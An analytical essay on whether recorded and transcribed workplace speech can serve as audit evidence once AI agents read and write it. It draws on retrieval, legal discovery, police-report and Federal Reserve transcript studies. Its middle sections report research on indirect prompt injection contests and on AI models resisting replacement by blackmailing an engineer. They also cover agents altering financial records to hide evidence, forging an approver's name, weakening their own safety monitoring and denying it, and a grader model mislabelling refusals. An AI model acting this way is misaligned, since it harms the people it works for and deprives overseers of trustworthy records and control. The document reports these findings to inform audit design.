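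Two of their categories resemble questions an auditor would ask. With 50 records, the same model was right 69 per cent of the time about who had requested, written or passed on something, and 56 per cent of the time about what the records had shown at a particular moment. In one example, a team moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September, and the model gave the new date when asked for the deadline before the change. An auditor has to judge people by what they knew when they acted, so a tool that returns the latest version could make a clerk look careless for ignoring a condition that nobody had set yet.

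The evidence is mixed on whether these systems recognise when the archive contains no answer. In the 2025 benchmark, one model recognised only 6 per cent of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 72 per cent with 50 records, while every system that Sun and colleagues tested recognised all 20 in their set. Newer models do seem better at this, but they can only report that the retrieved passages contain no answer. If recall is incomplete, the archive may still contain one.

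### From a spoken remark to a search result

Search is the last of several steps at which a remark can disappear. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company records 70 per cent of the relevant conversations, transcribes 95 per cent of the important passages correctly, names the right speaker for 90 per cent, and retrieves 84 per cent. If the steps are independent:

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.84 ≈ 0.50

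The auditor ends up with about half of what people said, even though each rate seems fairly high on its own, and a perfect search tool would raise this only to 60 per cent. The transcription figure is probably too high for a lively meeting around one microphone.

Failures at the different steps probably aren't independent. A mumbled remark from the end of the table, for example, is likely to be both transcribed and attributed incorrectly. When failures affect the same passages, more of the other passages get through every step intact. With these four rates, the final share could be anywhere from 39 to 70 per cent, depending on how much the failures overlap. The passages an auditor most needs may be less likely than average to get through, since people can choose to have awkward conversations where nothing records them.

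An auditor is more likely to find evidence of something that people mentioned repeatedly. If they mentioned the approval on three occasions, and each mention had an independent 50 per cent chance of reaching her, she would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one. She will probably find a decision that a team discussed all week, but she may miss a quiet objection that someone raised once.

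The chain also shows how little an empty search proves. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the finance manager did or didn't approve the payment aloud, and that she would have done so only once. If the auditor searches and finds nothing, the chance that an approval existed falls from 50 per cent to:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent

That is some evidence against the clerk who says she heard an approval, but nobody should discipline her on the strength of it.

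### What a lawsuit adds to a search

Lawyers' searches are imperfect too, but the opposing side wants to find the mistakes. *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal case in California, made the limits of that protection clearer. Andrew Peck, a former judge who in 2012 wrote the first opinion approving machine-assisted review, calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI making the final decisions about relevance (*Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, 2026).

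LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would first apply 25 search strings to employees' files and then let aiR decide which of the remaining documents were relevant, with people checking samples from each category. The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings, run the AI over everything, and disclose its elusion estimates, its error rates and the number of people checking its work. Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests on 1 July 2026. She noted that LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of data without the strings, and that the plaintiffs hadn't shown any defect in them. To get the metrics, the plaintiffs would have had to identify a specific deficiency, and the size of the target population (204,444 documents) didn't count as a deficiency.

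The decision treats generative AI like any older review tool, which seems fair given the similar results in Cormack and Grossman's analysis. Its treatment of search strings is less reassuring. A document that the strings miss never reaches the AI, so the problem that Blair and Maron found can return at this first step, and a recall figure for the AI alone would not reveal it. If the strings caught 60 per cent of the relevant documents and the AI then caught 88 per cent of those, overall recall would be 53 per cent. The plaintiffs also can't obtain the metrics they would need to show a deficiency.

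LinkedIn still had to disclose its use of the tool under rules agreed earlier in the case, and Beeler ordered the two sides to discuss whether the strings were adequate. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order doesn't bind other courts. Parties can also negotiate for more in advance. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts the LinkedIn case with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the two sides agreed on a protocol with separate terms for generative AI.

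American law adds pressure to search thoroughly. As Grossman and Cormack explain, a lawyer must certify that a response to a discovery request follows a reasonable inquiry, and courts treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer. Once the parties expect a lawsuit, they must also preserve relevant records, even those they would normally delete. Because an opponent may challenge the result, lawyers also have a reason to sample the documents their search excluded.

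An internal audit often has none of these protections. The department that ran the agent may choose the search terms, stop when it is satisfied and report that it found nothing, while the transcripts are deleted on schedule. The clerk whose account made the payment usually has no right to ask what anyone searched for. A company could add some of these protections cheaply by suspending deletion as soon as someone questions an agent's action, letting the clerk add search terms, and having someone outside the department read a sample of the passages the audit excluded from the week of the payment.

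## When agents read and write the archive

An auditor who searches the archive after the $48,000 payment can treat it like a bank statement, as evidence from outside the system she is checking, only if agents have neither used the archive nor added to it. At some companies, agents already do both. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as writing that many people there connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that colleagues dislike it when somebody else's ChatGPT asks them for help. If a company indexes its chat, such messages end up in the archive beside the ones people wrote.

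A passage that an agent reads in the archive can cause the action an auditor is trying to explain. When an agent writes to the archive, its own account becomes part of the evidence about it.

### From a remark to an action

If a finance manager tells her staff, "Get that backlog cleared before quarter end," an agent that later retrieves the remark may pay every open invoice, even though she may not have expected an agent to read it.

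Misunderstandings become a problem at what *Voice Agents* (2026) calls the "commitment boundary", the point where a system stops treating its reading of what somebody said as provisional and stores it, builds a plan on it or turns it into a request for action. In a live conversation, the speaker may notice a misunderstanding and correct it. If an agent retrieves the transcript a day later, the speaker isn't there, so the agent has to stop and ask her.

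Some software crosses this boundary when it takes notes. *Speak for Me* (2026) prepares a language model to take part in meetings as someone's delegate, and includes rules for condensing earlier discussion. Under these rules, the model must rephrase what a participant said as an instruction to the delegate, starting with a verb such as "Propose" or "Commit". It must also keep questions separate from decisions and never attribute one speaker's reasons to another. These notes are sensible for a delegate, but a payment agent that found them in an archive would be reading instructions that nobody had given in that form.

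Better search would not solve this problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use stored information about people, found that many failures came after retrieval. The retrieved item was usually relevant, but the model misused it, for example by treating a past preference as the current goal or applying one person's preference to a whole group.

An agent reading a transcript may take a joke seriously, because transcription removes the tone of voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems that work directly from audio, which gave them a better chance of recognising tone than an agent reading text. In one scenario, the system recruited volunteers for a food drive, and the caller agreed in a sarcastic voice. All four systems signed the caller up in all five runs. In another, a caller authorised an $8,400 bank transfer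 in a frightened voice, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

Three of the four systems could reliably detect the sarcasm or fear when asked about it directly, so they could recognise the emotion but didn't act on it. When explicitly told not to rely on the wording alone, they escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls but refused only one of the 20 sarcastic calls. The voices were synthetic and the scenarios few, although human listeners recognised the intended emotion every time. A language model given only the written words did much worse at detection, judging the speaker sarcastic in 5 of 20 runs and frightened in none.

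When someone voices a half-formed idea, even their tone may not show that they are thinking aloud. Summaries sometimes make this worse by presenting tentative talk as a decision, and an agent may read only the summary. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents act on such remarks from a real meeting archive.

### Decisions that no longer hold

An archive keeps both the decision a team made in March and the one that replaced it in June. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested how well search tells such versions apart, using 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When asked for the current fact, a common search method that ranks statements by similarity of meaning put an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time. In the cyclist example, both versions name the cyclist, so they match the question about equally well.

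Sorting the top two results by date cut this to 5 per cent. But the model that writes the answer still received both the old and new statements, and one of the two models tested gave fewer correct answers than it had without the sorting. When every later statement used a shortened name, the share of questions for which the search ranked the current fact first fell from 46 to 11 per cent, or from 93 to 74 per cent with sorting by date. People in meetings often shorten names or say only "them".

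An agent can also fail to check whether a decision still holds. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) had models inherit six one-line notes, each linked to its source, and let them look up two of the sources before deciding what to do. One note reported that a discount had lost customers and banned its reuse, but a newer record had withdrawn the ban. Six models looked up that note's source in about one run in five and followed the withdrawn ban in about three runs out of four. Ten other models did so in 63 per cent of runs.

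When the experiment forced the lookup, the six models made the right decision in 145 of 150 runs, so they accepted the correction once they had it. They also usually found it when they could look up four sources instead of two. With two lookups, most of the problem went away when a one-sentence instruction told the models to prioritize notes that state a limit. Showing the date of the latest record did little.

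An agent that reads a note of this kind, such as "Wait until the audit is done," might hold a supplier's payment for weeks after the audit has ended. The experiment tested only withdrawn bans, and agents may handle withdrawn permissions differently. In a payments department, acting on a withdrawn permission would be a more expensive mistake than obeying a withdrawn ban.

The best way to update an archive for an agent can be bad for an auditor. In Murshed's main test, overwriting each old fact when a new one arrived gave excellent results, provided the software recognised that both statements concerned the same thing. But an auditor needs to know what the agent could have read on a given day, and overwriting destroys that evidence. Murshed also tested a method that keeps the old statement and marks it as invalid. A company that uses its archive as evidence should choose a similar method.

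### Text planted by an outsider

Many archives contain words from outsiders, in emails, shared documents and calls with customers. Outsiders can plant instructions for an agent in such text, which is known as indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

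The researchers call these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Developers have also released stronger models since. But even a rate of half a per cent is worrying if an attacker can keep trying.

In most of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it in its final reply. An employee who reads that reply has no reason to complain, so nobody starts an audit. If someone becomes suspicious later, the planted text is in the archive among everything else the agent could have read. The auditor then needs to know whether the agent retrieved it.

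### What an agent can do with private speech

An agent can also understand a private remark correctly and still misuse it. In a 2025 experiment called "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

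Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had planted the compromising fact and left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. They acknowledged that real workplaces offer many more. The figures therefore don't indicate how often an office agent would blackmail anyone, but they do show that these models could find a private fact in ordinary correspondence and recognise that it could be used as leverage.

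Later Claude models do far better on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the earlier failures mainly to safety training that consisted mostly of chat and included almost no examples of a model using tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test. Such training can improve a test score without fixing the wider problem, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. The later models' results are more reassuring because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to the company, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score.

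Some of that improvement may depend on models recognising that they are being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues mention in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed internal signs that it knew it was being tested. They also describe a newer simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro dug up a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member. They were deliberately looking for failures, so these cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

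The 2025 experiment needed only one compromising secret. A year of transcribed office conversation would include discussion and gossip about illnesses, quarrels and job searches. Even if agents very rarely misuse private facts, they have more opportunities to do so when they can read everything people say.

Careless disclosure is probably a more common problem than blackmail. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks in which an agent gathered material from sources such as emails, chats and meetings, then wrote to someone. The agent had to include what the recipient needed and leave out what was private. Nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed.

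Agents disclosed more when writing to a superior than to a subordinate; for GPT-5, the rates were 36 and 24 per cent. An agent that attends meetings on an executive's behalf also reports to a superior, and the staff in the meeting may never see what it tells the executive.

### Minutes written by the system under audit

Agents also write many of the documents that people later consult to find out what happened. *GADR* (2026) describes agents that find software design decisions in meeting transcripts and draft a formal record of each one. In a preliminary evaluation, the agents captured most of the decisions that experts had identified. *GADR* calls for a person to review every draft and argues that reviewing takes less effort than writing. But a reviewer who puts in little effort may approve a record that is slightly wrong.

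Suppose an agent writes in the minutes of Monday's meeting that the finance manager approved the $48,000, when she only complained about the backlog. The payment agent retrieves the minutes and pays. It then writes in its weekly report that it made an approved payment, and a third agent copies that line into a summary for the board. The auditor finds three documents that mention an approval, all based on the first agent's misreading.

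The likelihood ratio introduced earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that a document is five times as likely to mention an approval if there was one. Three independent documents would give:

5 × 5 × 5 = 125

If two of them only repeat the minutes, the ratio is still 5. An auditor who can't tell copies from separate observations could overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 25.

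Correcting the original error may not be enough either. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents stored facts along with conclusions drawn from them. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in place, 90.7 per cent of later answers were right, compared with 99.6 per cent when they removed the conclusion too. The longer an error went unnoticed, the more conclusions came to depend on it. A company that corrects the minutes of a meeting should therefore also find every report based on them.

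Financial auditors check a company's balance with its bank even when they trust the company, because a mistake in the company's books will also appear in any report drawn from them. Similarly, if an agent misread the finance manager's remark, signing the minutes wouldn't correct the misreading. The agent will probably make the wrong payment and then give a sincere but wrong explanation of it.

An agent with permission to edit records can also destroy evidence. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked an agent to tidy up files, including a record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The agents were mostly doing what their user wanted, so the risk is realistic in a workplace where the person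 under investigation can instruct the agent. In a separate simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro forged an approver's name without being asked. Outside simulations, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one had denied it.

An AI model that reviews another model's actions may be biased by the consequences of its verdict. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In each case the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 per cent of calls when told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, and in 3 per cent when told the same about the opposite label.

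A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7 and 23 per cent. Models from other developers made far fewer errors even without it, but the researchers had chosen cases involving issues that Claude models tend to prioritise. A company using a model as an auditor could reduce the risk of such errors by defining the rule precisely and not telling the model the consequences of its verdict.

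### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

American police forces have already had to decide what to keep when AI writes an official record from a recording. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera. The officer chooses the recording, describes the type of incident and can add typed or spoken notes. A language model then drafts a report for the officer to correct and sign. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI for reports.

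SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts the best-known mistake in an AI-drafted police report. A camera in Heber City, Utah, picked up *The Princess and the Frog* from a television, and the draft said the officer had turned into a frog. This mistake is harmless because no officer would sign the report. The article identifies a greater risk in a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached towards it.

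In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF published an investigation of what Draft One kept. The recording survived, along with the final report and a log entry showing that an officer had requested a draft, but the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the original draft, nobody could tell which sentences came from the software. EFF asks whether the software might treat a "yeah" meant as "I'm listening" as a confession, and in a meeting the same word could be mistaken for approval.

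The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 because it required them to include a sentence disclosing the use of AI and could search for that sentence.

California has since changed the rules with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, covers most of what EFF found missing.

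| Record | Draft One | What SB 524 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Kept in Axon's evidence system | An audit trail identifying the footage used |
| First AI draft | Discarded, as EFF found in 2025 | Kept for as long as the official report |
| Officer's notes to the AI | Not stored, though a log shows whether there were any | Nothing specific |
| User of the AI | Logged, but hard to compile across a department | An audit trail naming the person |
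| Final report | Kept, with disclosure of AI use depending on the department | Disclosure, the program's name and a signed statement that the facts are correct |

EFF argued in 2025 that Draft One could not comply with the bill. The contents page of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a report on the retention of original drafts, so Axon appears to have since added draft retention.

The law doesn't require anyone to keep the notes an officer types before the software writes the first draft. If that draft describes the suspect reaching into his waistband, a defence lawyer can establish that the officer didn't add the phrase while editing, but the officer may have put it in the notes. The lawyer would have to compare the draft with the footage, and still might not learn whether a mistake was the officer's or the software's.

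Some police departments set Draft One to insert obvious errors that the officer must remove before using the text. This helps check that the officer read the draft, but it doesn't show that the officer compared it with the recording. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, went further and refused all narratives produced with the help of AI, according to EFF.

Companies that use AI to write minutes face most of the same problems with fewer protections. A defendant's lawyer has a strong reason to challenge a police report, and the footage usually still exists. In an office, the person reviewing the minutes may be the manager whose decision is in question, and the company may have deleted the audio as soon as the software finished the transcript.

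### How a company could keep its evidence independent

The audio is the one part of the record that no language model has rewritten. Keeping all of it would be intrusive, so a company could keep only the audio of meetings whose transcripts an agent has used, and only until the period for complaints has passed. The company would have to delay deletion long enough to learn which meetings those are. The audio should be stored where neither the agents nor the department that runs them can alter or delete it.

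Machine-written text needs a label that names the model and the source passages, and that stays with the text when someone copies it into another document. The company should also keep the first draft so that an auditor can see what a person changed. SB 524 shows that a legislature considered this practical for police forces, which write far more reports than most companies write minutes. With such labels, an auditor could trace the three documents about the $48,000 back to one set of minutes and count them as one source. A payment agent could also follow a rule never to treat a machine-written summary as an approval.

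Finally, the company needs a log of which passages an agent retrieved before it acted, because, as Nakayashiki writes, "provenance availability is not provenance use". A link from the minutes to the transcript shows that the agent could have checked what the finance manager said, while the log shows whether it did. The log should contain each search, the time, and the exact version of every passage that reached the model. The search service should write the log so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it read.

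Companies already need much of this for serious incidents. In its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI tells customers to preserve request identifiers, tool calls and application records after its monitoring stops an agent. It also warns that the monitoring may not flag an action until after it is complete. Monitoring may not flag an ordinary mistaken payment at all, so the retrieval log has to be running before anyone suspects a problem.

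A retrieval log raises the same privacy problem as any other detailed log. If the company stores only a pointer and a hash for each passage, it must keep the passage for as long as it keeps the log.

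## How being recorded changes what people say

A clerk who knows that the company will keep her words may prepare more carefully, or she may leave out a doubt that an auditor would later want to find. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they expect someone to record it or use it against them. A retrieval log can show which remarks reached an agent, but not what people held back.

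Very few studies have measured how being recorded changes what people say in offices. The most detailed evidence comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates, whose members are far more senior than most office workers and knew that the public would eventually read their words. Studies of factory work, monitoring software and AI notetakers cover more ordinary workplaces, but most did not measure whether people speak up.

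### Why an audience makes people prepare and conform

Economists trace both reactions to career concerns, meaning that people's future jobs, pay and standing depend on how able others think they are. In Bengt Holmström's standard model, nobody can observe ability directly, so employers infer it from results. If employers can see results more precisely, a good performance improves a worker's reputation more, which gives the worker a stronger reason to work hard. This is the discipline effect, in which people prepare better and work harder because others can observe them.

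The strength of the incentive depends on how far one performance can change people's opinion. In a simplified form:

weight of one meeting = m / (k + m)

Here m is the precision of the evidence observers get from the meeting, and k is the precision of what they already know about the speaker. As an invented example, suppose k is 10 for a newcomer and 40 for a veteran, and a transcript raises m from 1 to 4. The weight rises from 0.09 to 0.29 for the newcomer, but only from 0.02 to 0.09 for the veteran.

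Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, use this reasoning to predict that less experienced people will react most when their words become public. Under the formula, veterans could react more if a single meeting already revealed nearly everything about a newcomer, because a transcript would then add little. But one meeting seldom reveals that much about anyone, so the prediction is reasonable.

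The same worry about reputation can make people disagree less, which is known as the conformity effect. Competent people tend to reach the right answer and so to agree with one another, which makes a lone dissenter look incompetent even when she is the only one who is right. Someone unsure of her ability is safer repeating the common view. Hansen and colleagues cite a study in which inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus forecast than experienced ones. They also quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, who said that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the Fed's governors more mildly.

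In theory, being recorded could also increase disagreement. People who are confident in their expertise may exaggerate their disagreement to show off what they know, and an audience gives them more reason to. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a transcript reduces disagreement.

### How the Federal Reserve found its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing up almost every word, and they kept a copy of the transcripts.

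Most members learned this in October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later committed to doing the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would replace real debate with "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

Because the change came from outside and surprised most members, researchers can treat it as a natural experiment. Members already knew about the tape recorder. The new information was that a permanent text existed and that outsiders would read it with the speakers' names attached. The studies therefore measure the effect of publication, and a transcript that only colleagues can read might have a smaller effect or none.

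A company's archive is less public than the Fed's transcripts, but its readers may include the people who decide the speaker's pay, and they can search it the same afternoon. Greenspan heard every objection in person before and after 1993, so publication gave him no new information about who opposed him. In a company, an absent executive may learn from the transcript of an objection she would otherwise never have heard. The effect on what people say could be weaker or stronger than at the Fed, and nobody has measured which.

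### What changed in the Fed's meetings

Hansen and colleagues compared meetings from the four years before November 1993 with those from the four years after. They followed the 19 members who were serving at the time of the discovery, so that new appointments couldn't account for the results. They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded, with much less chance to prepare. They expected more discipline in the first part and more conformity in the second.

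They counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used software to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics, then measured how wide a range of topics each member covered and how closely she followed her colleagues. On average, members made about one fewer statement in each policy discussion, a 16 per cent fall from 6.3.

Such an average could have other causes. The economy changed over those eight years, and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. The researchers therefore also compared members with different amounts of experience at the same meeting:

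y = member + meeting + η × experience + φ × (after 1993 × experience) + error

Here y is the measured behaviour, such as how many numbers a member used in a meeting. The "member" term captures each person's usual habits, and the "meeting" term captures anything that affected everybody that day, such as bad economic news. The η term allows for ordinary changes in how people speak as they gain experience. φ measures how the effect of a year of experience changed after 1993. For numbers in the prepared part, φ was −0.21, so a newcomer's count rose by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 numbers per meeting relative to that of a colleague with twenty more years at the Fed.

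The next table gives changes as percentages of the earlier average. "Newcomers" shows the extra change for a member with twenty fewer years of experience.

| Behaviour | Prepared part: everyone | Prepared part: newcomers | Policy discussion: everyone | Policy discussion: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
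| Questions asked | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Words spoken | +10%, borderline | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
| Predicted chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change | +3.5% |

In the prepared part, newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower agenda and put their views into a few long turns. Members talked more in total but interrupted and questioned each other less. This is close to what Greenspan had feared, although the record was far from empty.

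The result on dissent is weaker than the others, including the fall in questions. The researchers estimated which topics went with spoken dissent, then used each member's topics to predict whether he or she would agree with Greenspan. Members usually agreed, so a 3.5 per cent rise in predicted agreement amounts to a larger proportional fall in dissent. However, the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced their predictions with an earlier hand-made list of actual dissents, or when they sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40.

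To check for trends that had started earlier, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found no systematic pattern. But newcomers' use of numbers in the prepared part rose by a similar amount around that false date, though the rise was not statistically significant, so publication may not have caused all of the 48 per cent increase.

#### Why newer members gained influence

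Hansen and colleagues then asked whether newcomers' contributions had become more or less informative. They measured each member's influence with a score similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Members score highly if their colleagues, especially influential ones, go on to discuss the topics they raised. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose relative to veterans' by between 1.6 and 12.4 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

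That conclusion deserves some caution because conformity could produce part of the same result. Greenspan probably returned to many of his favourite topics from meeting to meeting, so a newcomer who started copying those topics would seem to predict what he discussed later without having influenced him.

A second measure is less open to this objection. It compares the topics members raised in the prepared part with those everyone discussed later the same day, and newcomers' prepared remarks had become less like their colleagues'. On this measure, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2 to 7 per cent, but the rise in their influence on Greenspan was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Newcomers probably did become better informed. But because the measure is based on shared topics, a member can score highly by getting everyone to discuss inflation, whether or not they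 tell the chairman he is wrong.

### Whether disagreement fell

Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first researchers to use the 1993 discovery. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, they compared what members said about Greenspan's proposals before and after it. They studied spoken disagreement because formal votes at the Fed are nearly always unanimous or close to it. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after the discovery, and the researchers interpret this as members being cautious about their reputations.

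In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, political scientists Gardner and Woolley (2017) dispute how much this shows. They point out that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only slightly, that new members were more moderate, and that Greenspan himself may have sought more agreement. For their own study, they listed words and phrases that people use when they reason, then counted the sentences containing at least one in every meeting from 1978 to 2007.

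The share of such sentences, a sign of reasoning, rose from 14.3 per cent before the change to 18.6 per cent after it, but the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in August 1987, six years before anyone knew about the transcripts. Once the researchers allowed for who was chairman, the state of the economy and several other factors, publication had no significant effect. Members used fewer contractions such as "I'm" immediately after the change, suggesting more formal speech, but this mostly wore off.

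These results are compatible with those of Meade and Stasavage. A member can argue at length, with evidence and careful logic, for the proposal the chairman has just made, so a count of reasoning words would show healthy debate even if nobody argued for an unpopular conclusion. Gardner and Woolley provide good evidence that the committee kept reasoning aloud, but much weaker evidence that members still said what they thought.

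The newest study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), covers more meetings and also finds that disagreement fell. It uses 5,570 individual recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and counts a member as disagreeing if their preferred interest rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before publication, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and about 4 for regional presidents.

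This complicates the claim that junior people react most. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation than the typical regional president, although governors are no more junior. But when Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from their data, the differences between newcomers and veterans grew, which led them to suggest that presidents may be the more sensitive group. The first study compares governors with presidents, while the second compares members by experience. Experience evidently only partly determines how much a person worries about an audience.

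Formal votes show an even larger gap. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) reports that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993. Regional presidents cast 72 in those last twenty years. Formal dissents were already public before 1993, so the transcripts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Governors may also have settled their differences before the meeting, as Calomiris and Mamaysky believe.

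#### Less disagreement, better decisions?

Less disagreement does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues built a mathematical model in which each member has imperfect information about the economy, leans towards high or low interest rates, and wants to look competent and unbiased. Fitted to the data, the model implies that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall, with members more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms. Overall accuracy improved mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings, which helped more than conformity hurt.

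The result depends heavily on the model, which estimates the right policy at each meeting from the recommendations themselves. It also concerns a choice that the same people make eight times a year using good data. An office worker who suspects that a new AI agent is misbehaving has no such routine, and her colleagues may not know there is a decision to make.

A smaller finding, which may apply more widely, is that regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely after 1993. If they had wanted only to impress a national audience, they should have paid less attention to local conditions, so they seem to have been speaking to people in their districts too. People adjust what they say to what their audience values. In a company whose executives are eager to use AI agents, staff who expect those executives to search the archive may try to sound eager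 too.

### Privacy and monitoring in ordinary workplaces

The best-known experiment outside central banking, Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), examined how workers at a huge mobile phone factory in China behaved when managers could see them. Bernstein placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers. The students found that their colleagues knew quicker methods but went back to the official one whenever a manager came near. Bernstein then hung curtains around some of the lines, so that workers could still see each other but managers could not easily watch them. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

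The workers had been hiding improvements because explaining them to a manager was more trouble than following the rules. Office staff may do the same with AI agents. A clerk who has learned not to trust an agent may quietly check every payment it prepares, but not mention this in a recorded meeting, where someone could ask why she isn't following the approved process. The company would then lose a useful safeguard and not learn that the agent needs one. However, Bernstein measured how many phones the workers assembled rather than whether they gave warnings, and a curtain around a team provides a different kind of privacy from an unrecorded conversation.

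Other researchers have pooled many studies of electronic monitoring, which includes software that tracks calls, keystrokes or output. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with 23,461 people in total and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. They did find that it increases stress. Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 studies in the same year and reported these average correlations with monitoring:

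| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Harmful behaviour at work | 0.09 |

These effects are small. Monitoring accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress (the square of the correlation). The performance result matters more here, because it suggests that the discipline effect at the Fed doesn't extend to work in general. A committee member could respond to an audience by studying more data before the meeting, but a call-centre worker whose software counts her calls may have no comparable way to improve. These analyses also provide little evidence about speech, since few monitoring studies measure whether people raise problems.

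### What is known about AI notetakers

The largest dataset on recorded office meetings comes from Read AI, a company that sells recording software. Its *Power Dynamics in Meetings* covers 159,870 online and hybrid meetings over 60 days. After adjusting for the number of people in each group, it found that managers spoke only about 3 per cent more than other staff, and women about 9 per cent more than men. Read AI suggests that people share speaking time more evenly when they know software is recording what they say.

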